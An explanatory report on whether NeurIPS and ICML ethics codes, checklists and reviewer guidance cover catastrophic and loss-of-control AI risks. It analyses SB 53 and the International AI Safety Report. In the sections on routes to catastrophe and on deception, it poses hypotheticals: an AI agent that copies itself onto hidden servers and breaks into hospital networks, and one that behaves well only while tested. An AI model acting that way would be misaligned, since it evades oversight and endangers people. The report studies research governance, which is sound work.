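# Whether the NeurIPS and ICML ethics rules cover catastrophic and loss-of-control risks

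## What are these ethics rules, and which risks are in question?

The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) are two of the largest annual conferences in machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn from data. Both publish research papers after other researchers have reviewed them, and both require authors to follow written ethics rules. These rules cover matters such as the treatment of human subjects, the handling of personal data and the effects of the work on society.

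Researchers and lawmakers also worry that AI systems could help someone kill large numbers of people or could escape human control. Whether the ethics rules cover these risks depends on the wording of half a dozen documents, who must follow each one, and what counts as a catastrophe.

### The conferences, and why acceptance matters

ICML's most recent conference was in Seoul in July 2026. According to its fact sheet (ICML, 2026), the main track, the stream for ordinary research papers, had 24,661 submissions and 6,552 acceptances, or about 27 percent. The fact sheet lists in-person attendance as 20,456 when the conference opened. Attendance in 2017 was 2,429.

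NeurIPS is of similar size. *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (NeurIPS, 2025) reports that the conference received 21,575 valid main-track submissions that year and accepted 5,290, or 24.52 percent. The 2026 conference runs from 6 to 12 December in Sydney, and NeurIPS has added official satellite meetings in Atlanta and Paris (NeurIPS, 2026).

In machine learning, employers, funders and universities treat a paper at one of these conferences as a mark of quality, much as other sciences treat a journal article. In March 2026, several Chinese scientific societies called for a boycott of NeurIPS because its handbook said it could not accept submissions from institutions under certain US sanctions. According to Global Times' *Top AI conference NeurIPS issues apology for following US sanctions policy*, the China Association for Science and Technology said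 it would no longer recognise NeurIPS 2026 papers as representative outputs in its evaluations. Global Times is a Chinese state-affiliated paper and not neutral, but the threat only makes sense if such papers normally count. NeurIPS apologised and revised the passage.

A conference can enforce its ethics rules by rejecting a paper, which is a loss for the researchers who wrote it, but it cannot fine them or close their laboratory.

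### One paper, from submission to decision

For ICML 2026, for example, authors submitted an abstract by 23 January and the full paper, with up to eight pages of main text, by 28 January. They left their names off because reviewing is double-blind, meaning that authors and reviewers do not learn each other's identities. The program chairs, who organise that year's conference, had overall responsibility and the final say on acceptance and on the year's rules of review. The chairs change between conferences. *New Peer Review Policies for ICML 2027*, by Huang, Mairal and colleagues on the new team, announces the call for papers for the next conference, in Rio de Janeiro.

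Each paper then goes to several reviewers for the main review. Many of them are authors themselves, since ICML requires nearly every submission to supply at least one author as a reviewer. ICML's timetable had reviewers bid for papers they felt able to judge, receive their assignments by 11 February and submit their reviews by 12 March. On the review form, they rate a paper's soundness, presentation, significance and originality from 1 to 4 and make an overall recommendation from 1 to 6. They also answer whether the authors have adequately discussed the work's limitations and potential negative societal impact. A separate field lets them flag the paper for ethics review.

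An area chair oversees a paper's reviewers, chases late reviews, leads the discussion and recommends a decision. ICML wants area chairs with long reviewing experience and broad knowledge of the field. The load is heavy for volunteers. In *ICML 2026 Area Chair Experience*, the blogger leimao reported being assigned 16 papers, more than at any earlier conference, and finding it hard to fit the work around a day job. This is one person's account, but it gives some idea of how much time an area chair has for questions outside the science.

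From 24 March to 7 April, authors and reviewers argued in writing, in three rounds of at most 5,000 characters each. Reviewers and area chairs talked among themselves until 12 April, and authors learned the outcome on 30 April. NeurIPS uses a similar process later in the year. Its area chairs make an initial decision together with a senior area chair, who supervises about ten of them. The senior area chairs then review the proposed decisions with the program chairs.

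When a paper is flagged, an ethics reviewer also reads it and comments on its ethical risks. NeurIPS (2026) asked each volunteer to take up to five papers, either in the main ethics review period of 6 to 20 July or in an emergency period that ran until 13 August. Ethics reviewers cannot reject a paper at either conference, but the program chairs can in extreme cases, regardless of its scientific merit.

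### Which document binds whom

The main ethics text at NeurIPS is the Code of Ethics, which lists the harms authors should consider and the conduct the conference forbids. It applies to submitting authors and to members of the program and organising committees, including reviewers and chairs. A separate Code of Conduct covers professional behaviour and research integrity. Roughly, an invented result is a matter for the Code of Conduct, while the Code of Ethics covers genuine results that could hurt people.

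Two further documents apply the Code. The first is the paper checklist, which covers reproducibility, ethics and societal impact and which authors must complete and attach to their paper. The second is the main track handbook, in which NeurIPS (2026) sets out the year's procedure for authors, reviewers, area chairs and senior area chairs. The Code itself carries over from year to year. The menu of NeurIPS's *2026 Conference* site still links to it at a 2023 address, while the call for papers, the handbook and the reviewing guidelines each have their own 2026 page.

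The handbook also reprints the Code, with slight differences from the standing page. The list of societal harms is the same in both except for a phrase on surveillance, so the choice of copy doesn't affect whether the list includes a catastrophic harm. On the standing page, NeurIPS reserves the right to reject the presentation of work that violates the Code. In the handbook, it adds that it may revoke a paper's publication status, remove people from the reviewing system and inform their home institutions. The added passage refers to "colluding parties", which fits the handbook's rule against collusion between authors and reviewers better than it fits a dangerous paper, and the passage appears to have been copied from that rule.

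ICML's research ethics rules, which the organisers adapted from the NeurIPS Code, are on its *Research Ethics* page, and authors must follow them. The call for papers also requires authors to write an impact statement, a section on the ethical aspects and future societal consequences of their work. The reviewer instructions contain the review form and refer reviewers to the research ethics rules for guidance on when to flag a paper. Like NeurIPS, ICML keeps peer-review conduct and professional conduct in separate policies.

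| Document | Whom it binds | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS Code of Ethics | Authors, program committee, organisers | Lists harms to consider and forbidden conduct |
| NeurIPS paper checklist | Authors | Puts questions on reproducibility, ethics and societal impact |
| NeurIPS main track handbook | Authors, reviewers, area chairs, senior area chairs | Sets the year's procedure and reprints the Code |
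| ICML research ethics rules | Authors; reviewers use the categories when they flag | Sets out which risks authors must discuss |
| ICML call for papers | Authors | Requires the impact statement and outlines ethics review |
| ICML reviewer instructions | Reviewers | Contains the review form, with its ethics flag |

ICML's research ethics page refers readers to the NeurIPS Code for a fuller discussion of its categories. The Code is most naturally read as an aid to interpreting ICML's rules that adds no duties to them, because ICML tells authors to follow its own adapted text. An ICML reviewer who is unsure what a category covers still has good reason to consult the Code.

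### What counts as a catastrophe

In this report, catastrophic risk means the risk of mass casualties or very large economic damage, whatever the cause. The working threshold comes from California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. It is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than one billion dollars in damage to or loss of property, from a single incident. The exact number matters little, since a conference rule broad enough to cover an incident with 60 deaths would presumably cover one with 60,000.

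The rest of the statutory definition is narrower. It concerns a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a "frontier model" will materially contribute to harm on that scale, and a frontier model is one whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which only a few companies can afford. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of these things:

- giving expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
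- carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

SB 53 is useful here because it shows what lawmakers regard as catastrophic. The legislature excluded harm from information that a model outputs if people can already find it, in substantially similar form, from a source other than such a model. It also placed the duties on developers, not on conferences or on authors as such.

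Under the Act's definition, a model that escapes its developer's control poses a catastrophic risk only if the escape could foreseeably contribute to deaths, injuries or damage above the threshold. The Act sets a lower threshold for critical safety incidents, which the developer must report to the state. Loss of control of a frontier model counts as one if it causes a single death or bodily injury.

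The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by an international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, defines loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and control cannot readily be regained. A model that ignores a shutdown command in a laboratory test does not meet this definition, because the experimenters can still cut the power. The definition also sets no minimum number of casualties. An AI system could be out of control for months without hurting anyone, and a chemical plant can kill hundreds without any AI system being out of control. Loss of control and catastrophic risk therefore overlap only partly, and a rule might cover one but not the other.

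The 2025 edition of the same report distinguished active loss of control, in which systems work to undermine the people overseeing them, from passive loss of control, in which people hand over so many decisions, or understand the systems so poorly, that oversight becomes meaningless. The papers relevant to each kind could be on very different subjects.

### Three routes to it

The first route is deliberate misuse, in which a person uses an AI system to do harm. The NeurIPS Code's reading list includes a well-known demonstration, *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*, which Fabio Urbina and colleagues published in 2022. They took a model that proposes new drug molecules and normally avoids toxic ones, and changed it so that it proposed toxic ones instead. In under six hours it generated 40,000 candidate molecules that met their threshold, including the nerve agent VX.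 The researchers made none of them. The experiment showed that a small change turned a medical tool into one that searches for poisons. It did not show that a computer alone is enough for an attack, because making and spreading such a substance is much harder than listing it.

An accident involves no hostile intent. For example, a utility might use a learned controller, trained only on data from ordinary weather, to balance an electricity grid. In an extreme heatwave, the controller could misestimate demand and cut power to a region for days, and people would die in hospitals and overheated homes. The operators could switch the controller off at any moment, but they would act too late to prevent the deaths.

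The last route is a system acting outside human control. For example, an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks on computers with little supervision, could copy itself onto servers its developers cannot find. It could then break into hospital networks to get computing power for its task, without anyone having asked it to or being able to stop it.

Real cases may mix these routes, as when someone deliberately releases a poorly controlled agent, but separating them is useful because each requires a paper's author to consider something different. For misuse, the author has to consider who might want the work, and for accidents, where people will install it. For loss of control, the author has to judge how future systems will behave on their own, and the paper's contribution to that behaviour may be small and indirect. A typical contribution would be a general-purpose method, such as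 an optimisation algorithm. Thousands of systems may use it, most of them harmless, and the author will know few of them in advance.

### Named, covered by interpretation, set aside

A rule can treat a risk in one of three ways. The first is to name the risk outright. ICML gives hiring algorithms as an example of work whose authors should acknowledge the risk of bias, so a reviewer of such a paper only has to point to that line.

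A rule can cover other risks by interpretation if its wording is broad enough. In the Code, NeurIPS asks researchers to consider whether their technology could exclude people from services "such as healthcare, education or access to credit". Insurance isn't on that list, but the rule's meaning still covers a model that sets insurance premiums. However, a reviewer has to argue for that reading, and a colleague could disagree in good faith. The less a risk resembles the listed examples, the more the outcome depends on who reviews the paper.

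A rule can also set a risk aside, meaning it excuses authors from addressing it. ICML does this in part for some risks that arise when people apply general-purpose methods in "unforeseeable or speculative ways", which authors need not address comprehensively. If a rule doesn't mention a risk, a reviewer can still argue from the rule's purpose or a neighbouring clause that authors should address it, but if the rule sets the risk aside, authors can cite that text in reply. One document may treat the three routes to catastrophe differently, and NeurIPS and ICML may differ on the same route.

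## Which harms do the NeurIPS Code, checklist and reviewer guidance name?

The NeurIPS Code of Ethics names injury, death, misuse and serious accidents among the harms authors should consider. It doesn't mention catastrophes or AI systems that escape human control. A reviewer who believes the Code covers loss of control has to base that argument on its other provisions, mainly those on safety and security. The paper checklist makes that argument harder for general-purpose methods. NeurIPS came closest to addressing catastrophe or loss of control in a passage of its 2023 reviewer guidance, but the current handbook doesn't repeat that passage.

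### Harms of the research process

The NeurIPS Code separates harm caused during the research process from the consequences of the work for society. The list for the research process mostly protects study participants and people whose data researchers use. Authors must pay participants appropriately, and at least the region's minimum hourly rate for crowdsourced or contract work. If participants interact directly with researchers or with a technical system, authors must go through their institution's review process, or an equivalent informal one if no formal process exists. The rules on data cover privacy, consent, copyright, datasets that their creators have withdrawn, and whether a dataset represents its intended population.

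Several of these rules use "must" or "required", and many concern things that a reviewer can check, such as a wage or a licence. None of them covers physical danger to bystanders. If a team's AI agent escaped its test environment and damaged a hospital's computers, these rules wouldn't cover the patients, because the patients aren't participants in the study and the team isn't using their data. A reviewer would have to turn to the list on societal consequences, even though the harm happened before the team had published or released anything.

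### Eight areas of societal consequence

The NeurIPS list on society begins with a general duty for authors to communicate the "known or anticipated consequences of research" transparently, for instance in the checklist or a separate section of the paper. It then sets out eight areas "of particular concern", with much stronger wording for some than for others.

| Area | Operative verb | What it applies to |
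|---|---|---|
| Safety | "consider"; "do not accept" | Ways the technology could hurt or kill people; research aimed at deadlier weapons |
| Security | "consider"; "take concrete steps" | Security vulnerabilities and serious accidents; protection against them |
| Discrimination | "consider" | Excluding people or putting them at a disadvantage |
| Surveillance | "consult"; "should not be used" | Local law on bulk surveillance data; predicting protected categories or endangering well-being |
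| Deception and harassment | "communicate" | Theft, fraud, impersonation, political influence, hate speech |
| Environment | "consider" | Fossil fuel extraction, consumption, greenhouse gases |
| Human rights | "prohibit"; "strongly discourage" | Work that builds on or facilitates illegal activity; work that could deny people their rights |
| Bias and fairness | "consider"; "inspect" | Biased or limited models and datasets |

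Most of the rules require authors to consider or disclose harms. An author satisfies the "consider" part of the Safety clause by considering whether a technology could kill people, even if they decide that the benefits are worth it. Under the general duty, the author should also tell readers about the consequences they anticipate. NeurIPS prohibits outright only deadlier weapons and illegal activity.

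The Code does not use the words "catastrophe" or "catastrophic". "Autonomy" appears once, in a passage on legal compliance, where NeurIPS gives "bodily autonomy" as an example of a human right. The only mention of control is the phrase "controlled use", which refers to controlling the people who use a model rather than the model itself. It appears where NeurIPS tells authors to release high-risk models with safeguards, such as a code of conduct that users have to accept.

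The eight areas are not a closed list, since calling them "of particular concern" implies that there are other concerns. An author who expects a paper to make AI systems harder to control should therefore disclose this under the general duty, whether or not it falls under one of the eight. However, the duty covers only what is known or anticipated, which most naturally means by the authors. On that reading, an author who has never thought about loss of control has nothing to disclose about it. "Anticipated" could also mean anticipated by the field, which would include published warnings, but nothing else in the sentence supports this.

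The Code has no separate area for economic damage. Its closest wording is "serious accidents", in the Security clause. A software failure that destroyed enough property would meet SB 53's damage threshold even if nobody got hurt.

### What the Safety clause covers

Under Safety, NeurIPS asks contributors to think about "foreseeable situations" in which people could get hurt or die because of "their technology". This means technology that "can be used to harm, injure or kill people", whether the harm comes from using it directly, from its "side effects" or from misuse. The clause sets no minimum number of victims, so it covers a technology that could kill thousands as well as one that could kill a single person. The absence of the word "catastrophe" therefore makes little difference to deliberate misuse. If a submitted model designs toxic molecules, as Urbina and colleagues' did, a reviewer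 can rely on the clause's plain wording to say that the contributors should consider whether someone might use it to make a chemical weapon.

Whether the clause covers accidents and loss of control depends more on its exact wording. An event can be "foreseeable" without being likely. Read narrowly, the word limits the clause to situations that an author could describe in some detail, including who would use the technology and how people would get hurt. Read broadly, it covers any type of event that informed researchers consider a real possibility, even if nobody can say when or where it would happen.

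The earlier *NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Guidelines* (Bengio, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2021) used a narrower phrase, expecting authors to comment on "foreseeable applications of their work". (This is Samy Bengio, not Yoshua Bengio of the *International AI Safety Report*.) An application is something people build on purpose, whereas a situation can also be a failure that nobody wanted. The Code's drafters may not have intended this difference, but a reviewer can still rely on it.

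The clause makes more sense if "can be used" covers harm the user didn't intend, as when someone uses an agent for an ordinary task and people die as a side effect. If the words meant that a person must use the technology in order to hurt someone, "side effects" would have no purpose in the sentence, because a side effect is something the user didn't aim at. That narrow reading would also leave out an agent that breaks into hospital networks without anyone asking it to.

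It is harder to tell whether a paper's contribution counts as "their technology". If the paper presents an agent, the technology is the agent. But if it presents a faster optimisation algorithm, patients die only if another team uses the algorithm to train an agent, fails to test the agent properly and connects it to the internet. "Their technology" could mean only the algorithm, or it could include whatever people build with it. The broader reading would cover most papers at the conference, since nearly any useful method could end up inside a dangerous system. The Code has no guidance for reviewers on where to draw the line.

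The Safety clause can therefore be interpreted to cover loss of control when a paper presents a system that could foreseeably escape and hurt people. It doesn't cover an escape that hurts nobody, although this can still be a loss of control under the *International AI Safety Report*'s definition. Passive loss of control is also hard to fit under the clause, because it can happen so gradually that nobody could ever point to an injury in a particular situation.

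### Serious accidents

The Security clause covers applications that could "open security vulnerabilities or cause serious accidents when deployed in real world environments". Where such a risk exists, NeurIPS expects researchers to take concrete steps to recommend or implement protection against it. Security is the only one of the eight areas in which NeurIPS tells authors to protect people against a risk they have found. A reviewer who places a risk under Security can therefore ask for a safeguard as well as a paragraph of reflection.

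The learned controller that cuts off a region's electricity in a heatwave fits this clause almost exactly, because a utility has deployed it and the consequences are serious and unintended.

It is less clear whether harm from an escaped agent counts as an accident. In ordinary speech, that depends on what the people responsible intended. If a tiger escapes from a zoo and kills a visitor, people call it an accident, even though the tiger behaved normally. In this sense, harm from an escaped AI system is an accident as long as its developers and users didn't want it to happen. One could argue for a narrower reading, in which an accident is a malfunction, like a crash or a blackout. An agent that competently gathers computing power for its task would then fall outside the term, because it isn't malfunctioning.

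The word "deployed" is a bigger obstacle, because an agent could escape while researchers are still training or testing it. Deployment is a decision, so escaping doesn't count as being deployed, even if the agent is then in a real-world environment. The narrow reading is therefore stronger here. The word "applications" also excludes a general-purpose method more clearly than "technology" does in the Safety clause, because an optimisation algorithm is not an application.

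NeurIPS asks for protection against "such security risks", and an author would have a weak case for arguing that this means only vulnerabilities and not accidents. The sentence opens with "If this is the case", which refers back to both, and NeurIPS put both under the heading of Security.

### The ban on research into deadlier weapons

NeurIPS does not accept "research whose primary goal is to increase the lethality of weapons systems". This is the only rule in the Code under which NeurIPS refuses papers because they could cause deaths, and it is worded too specifically for reviewers to apply it to catastrophic risks in general.

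"Primary goal" refers to the purpose of the research, not its effects. Reviewers would do better to infer that goal from what a team built and how it measured success than from its stated purpose, since a team could present a missile-guidance algorithm as a way to track moving objects. A test that counts simulated kills would be strong evidence of a lethal goal. The word "primary" still leaves most dual-use research, meaning work with both peaceful and harmful uses, outside the rule. For example, a tracker that helps rescue helicopters and missiles equally well doesn't have lethality as its primary goal.

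Whether the ban applies to an experiment seems to depend largely on its purpose. Urbina and colleagues carried out theirs to warn other researchers, and the Code's reading list includes their article under "Dual use problem", which would be odd if the ban applied to work of that kind.

The terms "lethality" and "weapons systems" limit the ban further. A narrow reading of "weapons systems" might cover missiles and guns but leave out a nerve agent or a program for attacking hospital computers, while a broader reading would include anything designed as a weapon. Neither term refers to who controls the weapon. Suppose a paper describes drone software that removes the operator's ability to call off an attack. A human has lost control of the drone, but its explosive is no more powerful, so on a narrow reading its lethality is unchanged. One could fairly argue that the drone is more lethal because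 it will now kill people whom the operator would have spared, but this argument works only because the drone is a weapon. If a commercial AI agent escaped from a company's servers, the ban would not apply under any of these readings, because nobody had made it a primary goal to increase the lethality of anything.

### Illegal activity and deception

The Human Rights clause prohibits circulating work that "builds upon or facilitates illegal activity". A literal reading would ban any paper that made it easier to commit a crime, such as making a nerve agent or breaking into a hospital's network. It would also ban much ordinary computer security research, in which people publish attacks so that others can defend against them. NeurIPS clearly doesn't intend that, because elsewhere in the Code it tells authors who expose a vulnerability to follow the system owner's procedures for responsible disclosure.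 The prohibition must therefore be narrower, perhaps covering work that itself breaks the law or has a mainly criminal use. The Code leaves open the legal question of whether an AI system acting on its own can engage in "illegal activity".

The clause on deception covers "deceptive interactions that would cause harm". NeurIPS's examples, such as fraud, harassment and the impersonation of public figures, all involve people using AI to deceive other people. In active loss of control, the system itself might mislead the people overseeing it, for example by behaving well only while they are testing it. A reviewer could stretch the clause to cover this, but the Safety clause is a better basis for the concern because it already includes side effects.

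### The safety reading list

At the end of the Code, NeurIPS recommends one text for further reading on safety, *Key Concepts in AI Safety: An Overview*. Tim Rudner and Helen Toner wrote it in 2021 for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University. It introduces research on why machine learning systems behave in ways their designers didn't intend. Rudner and Toner sort the problems into robustness (whether a system works reliably in unfamiliar conditions), assurance (whether people can understand and monitor it) and specification (whether its goal is the one its designers had in mind).

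This recommendation is some evidence for a broad reading of the Safety clause. Assurance and specification are central to worries about loss of control, because a system that people can't monitor and that pursues the wrong goal could be hard to stop. If NeurIPS had thought safety was only about weapons and malicious users, it would probably have recommended something else. NeurIPS reprints the recommendation in its 2026 handbook, so it is still current.

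However, the text is weak evidence on its own, because it appears under "Further reading", next to material on choosing a software licence, and authors have no duty to read it. A reviewer can cite it to show that researchers normally count unintended behaviour as part of safety. An author can reply that NeurIPS could have included unintended behaviour in the clause but didn't.

### The checklist and foundational research

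The checklist turns the Code into questions that every author has to answer. The paper template for this year's conference has sixteen (NeurIPS, 2026), each answered with "yes", "no" or "N/A" and a justification of one or two sentences. Question 9 is whether the research conforms "in every respect" with the Code of Ethics. Question 10 is whether the paper discusses both positive and negative societal impacts. Question 11 is about safeguards for releasing risky data or models.

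The examples of negative impacts under question 10 are milder than the harms in the Code. NeurIPS lists disinformation, fake profiles, surveillance, unfair decisions, and privacy and security considerations. None involves injury or death. The list isn't exhaustive, but an author who relies on it for ideas is unlikely to think of mass casualties.

NeurIPS also asks authors to consider harms that could arise when people use the technology as intended and it works correctly, when they use it as intended but it gives incorrect results, and when they misuse it. The toxic-molecule model is an example of misuse, and the electricity controller is an example of incorrect results. An escaped agent doesn't fit any of the three cases well. Its users didn't intend the escape or any misuse, and "incorrect results" suggests a wrong output that somebody relies on rather than a system that keeps acting by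 itself. Incorrect results are still the closest match, and a conscientious author could discuss the risk there.

The NeurIPS program chairs introduced the checklist in 2021 to replace the separate broader impact section required the year before. *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021) lists disinformation, surveillance, the environmental cost of training huge models, fairness, privacy and security as examples of what authors might discuss. The chairs also raised the page limit from eight to nine pages and encouraged authors to use the space for societal impacts. Their post doesn't exempt foundational research, meaning work that isn't tied to a particular application. The NeurIPS (2022) author guidance does, and the current template keeps the exemption with some changes.

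| Point | 2022 guidance | 2026 template |
|---|---|---|
| Societal impact | Asks about potential negative impacts | Asks about positive and negative impacts |
| Foundational research | Warns that it may still have societal impacts | Has no such warning |
| Direct path to a negative application | Authors should point it out, "even if it's not specific to your work" | Authors should point it out |
| Generic optimisation algorithm | No need to mention that it could speed up Deepfakes | The same |
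| Mitigation | Authors "should" discuss it | Authors "could" discuss it |
| Safeguards for release | No separate question; gated release is one example of mitigation | A separate question |

The exemption applies when there is no "direct path" from a paper to a harm. If a paper improves the quality of generative models, which produce images or text, its authors may reasonably point out that people could use them to make Deepfakes, or convincing fake recordings and images. But if a paper presents "a generic algorithm for optimizing neural networks", NeurIPS doesn't expect its authors to mention that people could use it to train Deepfake models faster.

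This excludes much of the research that could contribute to loss of control. Better optimisation algorithms and better ways of training agents are general-purpose methods, and the path from them to an AI system beyond human control is long and indirect. The test doesn't depend on how bad the outcome would be, so it applies in the same way to an algorithm that slightly increases the risk of a million deaths and one that slightly increases the number of fake videos.

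The sentence about direct paths covers "any negative applications", so its wording supports an author who extends the exemption to a catastrophe. A reviewer could object that NeurIPS chose a fairly minor harm for its example, and that it would be strange to excuse someone from mentioning a grave danger because they needn't mention a small one. That objection is reasonable, but it rests only on the exemption's purpose.

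In the current template, answering "N/A" to question 10 means that the work has no societal impact. That is a strong claim for a method that thousands of systems may use. In 2022, NeurIPS told authors that "being foundational does not imply that research has no societal impacts", which a reviewer could have quoted against such an answer. That warning is now missing, so a reviewer has to make the point without it.

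The exemption is only guidance on what to write under question 10. It doesn't cancel the Safety clause, which question 9 covers by asking about the whole Code. An author can follow both by considering whether a new algorithm could contribute to people's deaths and then leaving the answer out of the paper, but reviewers couldn't tell whether the author had considered it.

Question 11 applies to fewer papers but is stricter. NeurIPS asks authors who release data or models with a "high risk for misuse", such as pre-trained language models, to describe their safeguards, such as usage restrictions or safety filters. This would cover a released model that could help someone make a biological weapon. A paper can answer "N/A" if it publishes only a method, or if the danger is that its model might act on its own, because the question is about misuse. NeurIPS acknowledges that effective safeguards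 are difficult and asks only for a good-faith effort.

Safeguards for papers with dangerous results can conflict with other parts of the rules. Under the Code, authors should make information such as code and model weights accessible for outside scrutiny, and give enough detail for others to reproduce their results. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model and often remove its safety filters. The checklist lets authors limit access to registered users as long as other researchers have some way to verify the results. It has no exception for results that would be dangerous for anyone to reproduce.

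### Many papers, one consequence

NeurIPS's *2023 Ethics Guidelines for Reviewers* (2023) addresses indirect harm more openly. It observes that most papers present general-purpose methods, while ethical concerns are easier to see in deployed applications. It adds that real-world impact "often emerges from the cumulative progress of many papers", which makes that impact hard to attribute to any one paper.

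Suppose thirty papers over three years each make AI agents a little better at planning, writing code or recovering from mistakes, and together they make it possible to build an agent that can copy itself between servers and repair itself. Each author can truthfully say that their own paper made little difference. If reviewers judge papers one at a time and ask only about each paper's direct effects, they will never flag the combined risk.

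The passage fits better with a duty to discuss what a line of research is leading to than with the view that it is unfair to ask authors about an impact nobody can attribute to their paper. NeurIPS called this a "common difficulty" but did not treat it as a reason to stay silent, and the same document expects submissions to discuss potential negative societal impacts. It also states that a paper's ethical consequences can come from its methodology as well as its application, and gives the example of a new attack on machine learning systems, for which authors should offer defences. However, NeurIPS gave no method for dividing the responsibility among thirty papers. The checklist handles the same difficulty by exempting authors from having to discuss the indirect harm.

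The 2023 guidelines were also more explicit than the Code about mass-casualty weapons. NeurIPS mentioned, in a list of potential harms it called non-exhaustive, that methods for drug discovery can also help design biochemical weapons. The Code gives no such example and only links to Urbina and colleagues' article.

### "Governable AI" and the ability to switch a system off

The same guidelines contain the closest thing to a rule about human control in any of these NeurIPS documents. They list six principles for managing the risks of AI: Responsible, Equitable, Traceable, Reliable, Governable and Trustworthy. Governable AI means designing systems that do what they are meant to do and that come with "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". People should also be able to detect and avoid unintended consequences.

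NeurIPS named no source for the principles, but the first five have the same names and order as the ethical principles for AI that the US Department of Defense adopted in February 2020, and almost the same descriptions. Under the principle of Traceable AI, "relevant personnel" should understand the technology. That is a natural term for a government department's staff but an odd one for researchers submitting a conference paper. We can only infer from this match that NeurIPS borrowed the principles, but a coincidence is very unlikely.

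The department wrote its principles for systems it would acquire and operate itself, and it can require an off switch before accepting a drone. Most NeurIPS authors don't deploy anything. A reviewer can ask the designers of an agent how someone would shut it down, but that question makes little sense for a proof about how fast an algorithm converges.

Where the Governable AI principle does apply, it covers loss of control more directly than anything in the Code. A system that nobody can deactivate clearly fails it, even if the system has hurt no one. Later in the guidelines, NeurIPS suggested that reviewers consider whether authors had thought about deception and unintended consequences, and whether anyone could disengage or deactivate a system that behaved in unintended ways.

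These instructions were weak, however. NeurIPS wrote only that a reviewer "may wish to consider" deactivation, and it raised the point in connection with misuse. It also wanted ethics to "guide, not limit" scientific discovery. A reviewer could have used the guidance to ask for a discussion of shutdown, but not to insist that every system have an off switch.

### What later guidance kept

By the following year, the principle had gone from the main instructions to ethics reviewers. NeurIPS's *2024 Ethics Reviewers Guidelines* (2024) told them to assess submissions for risks in at least one of eight areas:

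- studies with human subjects;
- privacy, consent and copyright in the use of data;
- the quality of the data and how well it represents people;
- safety and security;
- bias, discrimination and unfairness;
- harassment and deception;
- effects on the environment;
- human rights, which here include surveillance.

The eight areas in the 2024 list cover both halves of the Code, with three on the research process and five on society, and Safety is merged with Security. They are therefore different from the Code's own eight areas of societal consequence. An ethics reviewer worried about loss of control would have had to put it under "safety and security". The examples NeurIPS gave for that area were the misuse of autonomous weapons, misinformation and deepfakes. Autonomous weapons are close to the subject, but "misuse" again refers to the actions of the person using the weapon, not to a weapon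 that its user can no longer stop.

Under the 2024 guidelines, ethics reviewers were mainly to decide whether a concern flagged by a reviewer was valid, but they could also raise concerns that nobody had flagged. They were to judge whether the authors had done enough to address a risk, and NeurIPS noted that a paper need not resolve it completely.

The principle of governable AI doesn't appear in the text of the 2025 or 2026 guidance. NeurIPS's *2025 Reviewer Guidelines* (2025) contains the review form and advice on writing reviews, and refers reviewers to the conference's ethics guidelines for when to flag a paper. In the 2026 handbook, NeurIPS instead refers them to the Code of Ethics, which has never included the principle. NeurIPS (2026) explains how to judge theory papers, negative results and other types of contribution on a separate page of reviewing guidelines, which doesn't discuss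 ethics.

Ethics reviewers may still be able to use the principle. In its 2026 call for volunteers, NeurIPS mentions "Ethics Guidelines for Reviewers", the title of the 2023 document without the year. It cites them for the rules on anonymity, not for any principle about AI, and it may mean a later version. NeurIPS hasn't announced that it has withdrawn the 2023 text, so an ethics reviewer could reasonably quote it as background. But NeurIPS asks in the call for feedback in line with the Code, and an author could answer that the Code contains nothing about switching systems off.

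## What do ICML's ethics rules and impact statement ask of authors?

ICML asks authors to discuss the risks "directly associated" with their work, and its ethics rules don't mention catastrophes or loss of control. Since 2025, the rules have partly excused authors from addressing the more remote risks of general-purpose methods. NeurIPS has a similar exemption, but only as guidance on one checklist question, whereas ICML's appears next to the main duty. Many authors can meet ICML's other requirement, the impact statement, by copying two sentences from the call for papers.

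### Six categories, none of them safety

ICML gives reviewers six categories for flagging a paper, and under most of them it describes what it expects from authors.

| Category | ICML's examples | What authors should do |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, bias and fairness | Hiring algorithms | Acknowledge the risks and ideally analyse them |
| Inappropriate potential applications and impact | Weapons, as a human rights issue | Discuss the application's risks thoughtfully |
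| Responsible research practice | Research with human subjects | Show that they followed their institution's approval procedures or were exempt |
| Privacy and security | Data with personally identifiable information | Make reasonable efforts to keep people unidentifiable |
| Legal compliance | Copyrighted training data; practices banned by the EU AI Act | Follow the applicable law and address copyrighted data in the impact statement |
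| Research integrity | Plagiarism, fraud, collusion rings, prompt injection | Avoid all of these |

Prompt injection here means hiding text in a paper to influence an AI model that a reviewer might use. Integrity cases go to the program chairs instead of ethics review.

Unlike the NeurIPS Code, the list has no category for safety. The word "safety" appears only once on the page, in an exception that allows AI systems to infer emotions in workplaces and schools for medical or safety reasons. ICML doesn't mention injury, death or accidents.

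Weapons are the only example with an obvious link to mass casualties, and a reviewer could easily put a model that designs nerve agents in that category. The heading, "Inappropriate Potential Applications & Impact", is broader than the example, but it fits the other two routes to catastrophe less well. Balancing an electricity grid is an appropriate application, and an escaped agent is acting without anyone applying it, so a reviewer would have to rely on the word "impact" in both cases.

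These gaps matter less than they might seem to, because the categories only sort the flags and the review form adds an "Other" box. Authors must discuss any risk that falls under the general duty at the top of the page, even if it has no category. That duty was broader until 2025.

### How ICML narrowed the duty in 2025

ICML's 2024 *Publication Ethics* page took its main rule from NeurIPS. The rule was that authors should explain their decisions and potential mitigations "whenever there are risks associated with the proposed methods", the application or the data. ICML added that authors should make a reasonable effort to identify such risks. The 2025 page rewrites the duty and softens the wording of some examples.

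| Point | 2024 | 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risks to discuss | Those "associated" with the work | Those "directly associated" with it |
| Mitigation | Expected | "Strongly encouraged", where feasible |
| General-purpose methods | No exception | Authors need not address some risks comprehensively |
| Papers on weapons | Should recommend ways to reduce the risks | "May" recommend them, where appropriate |
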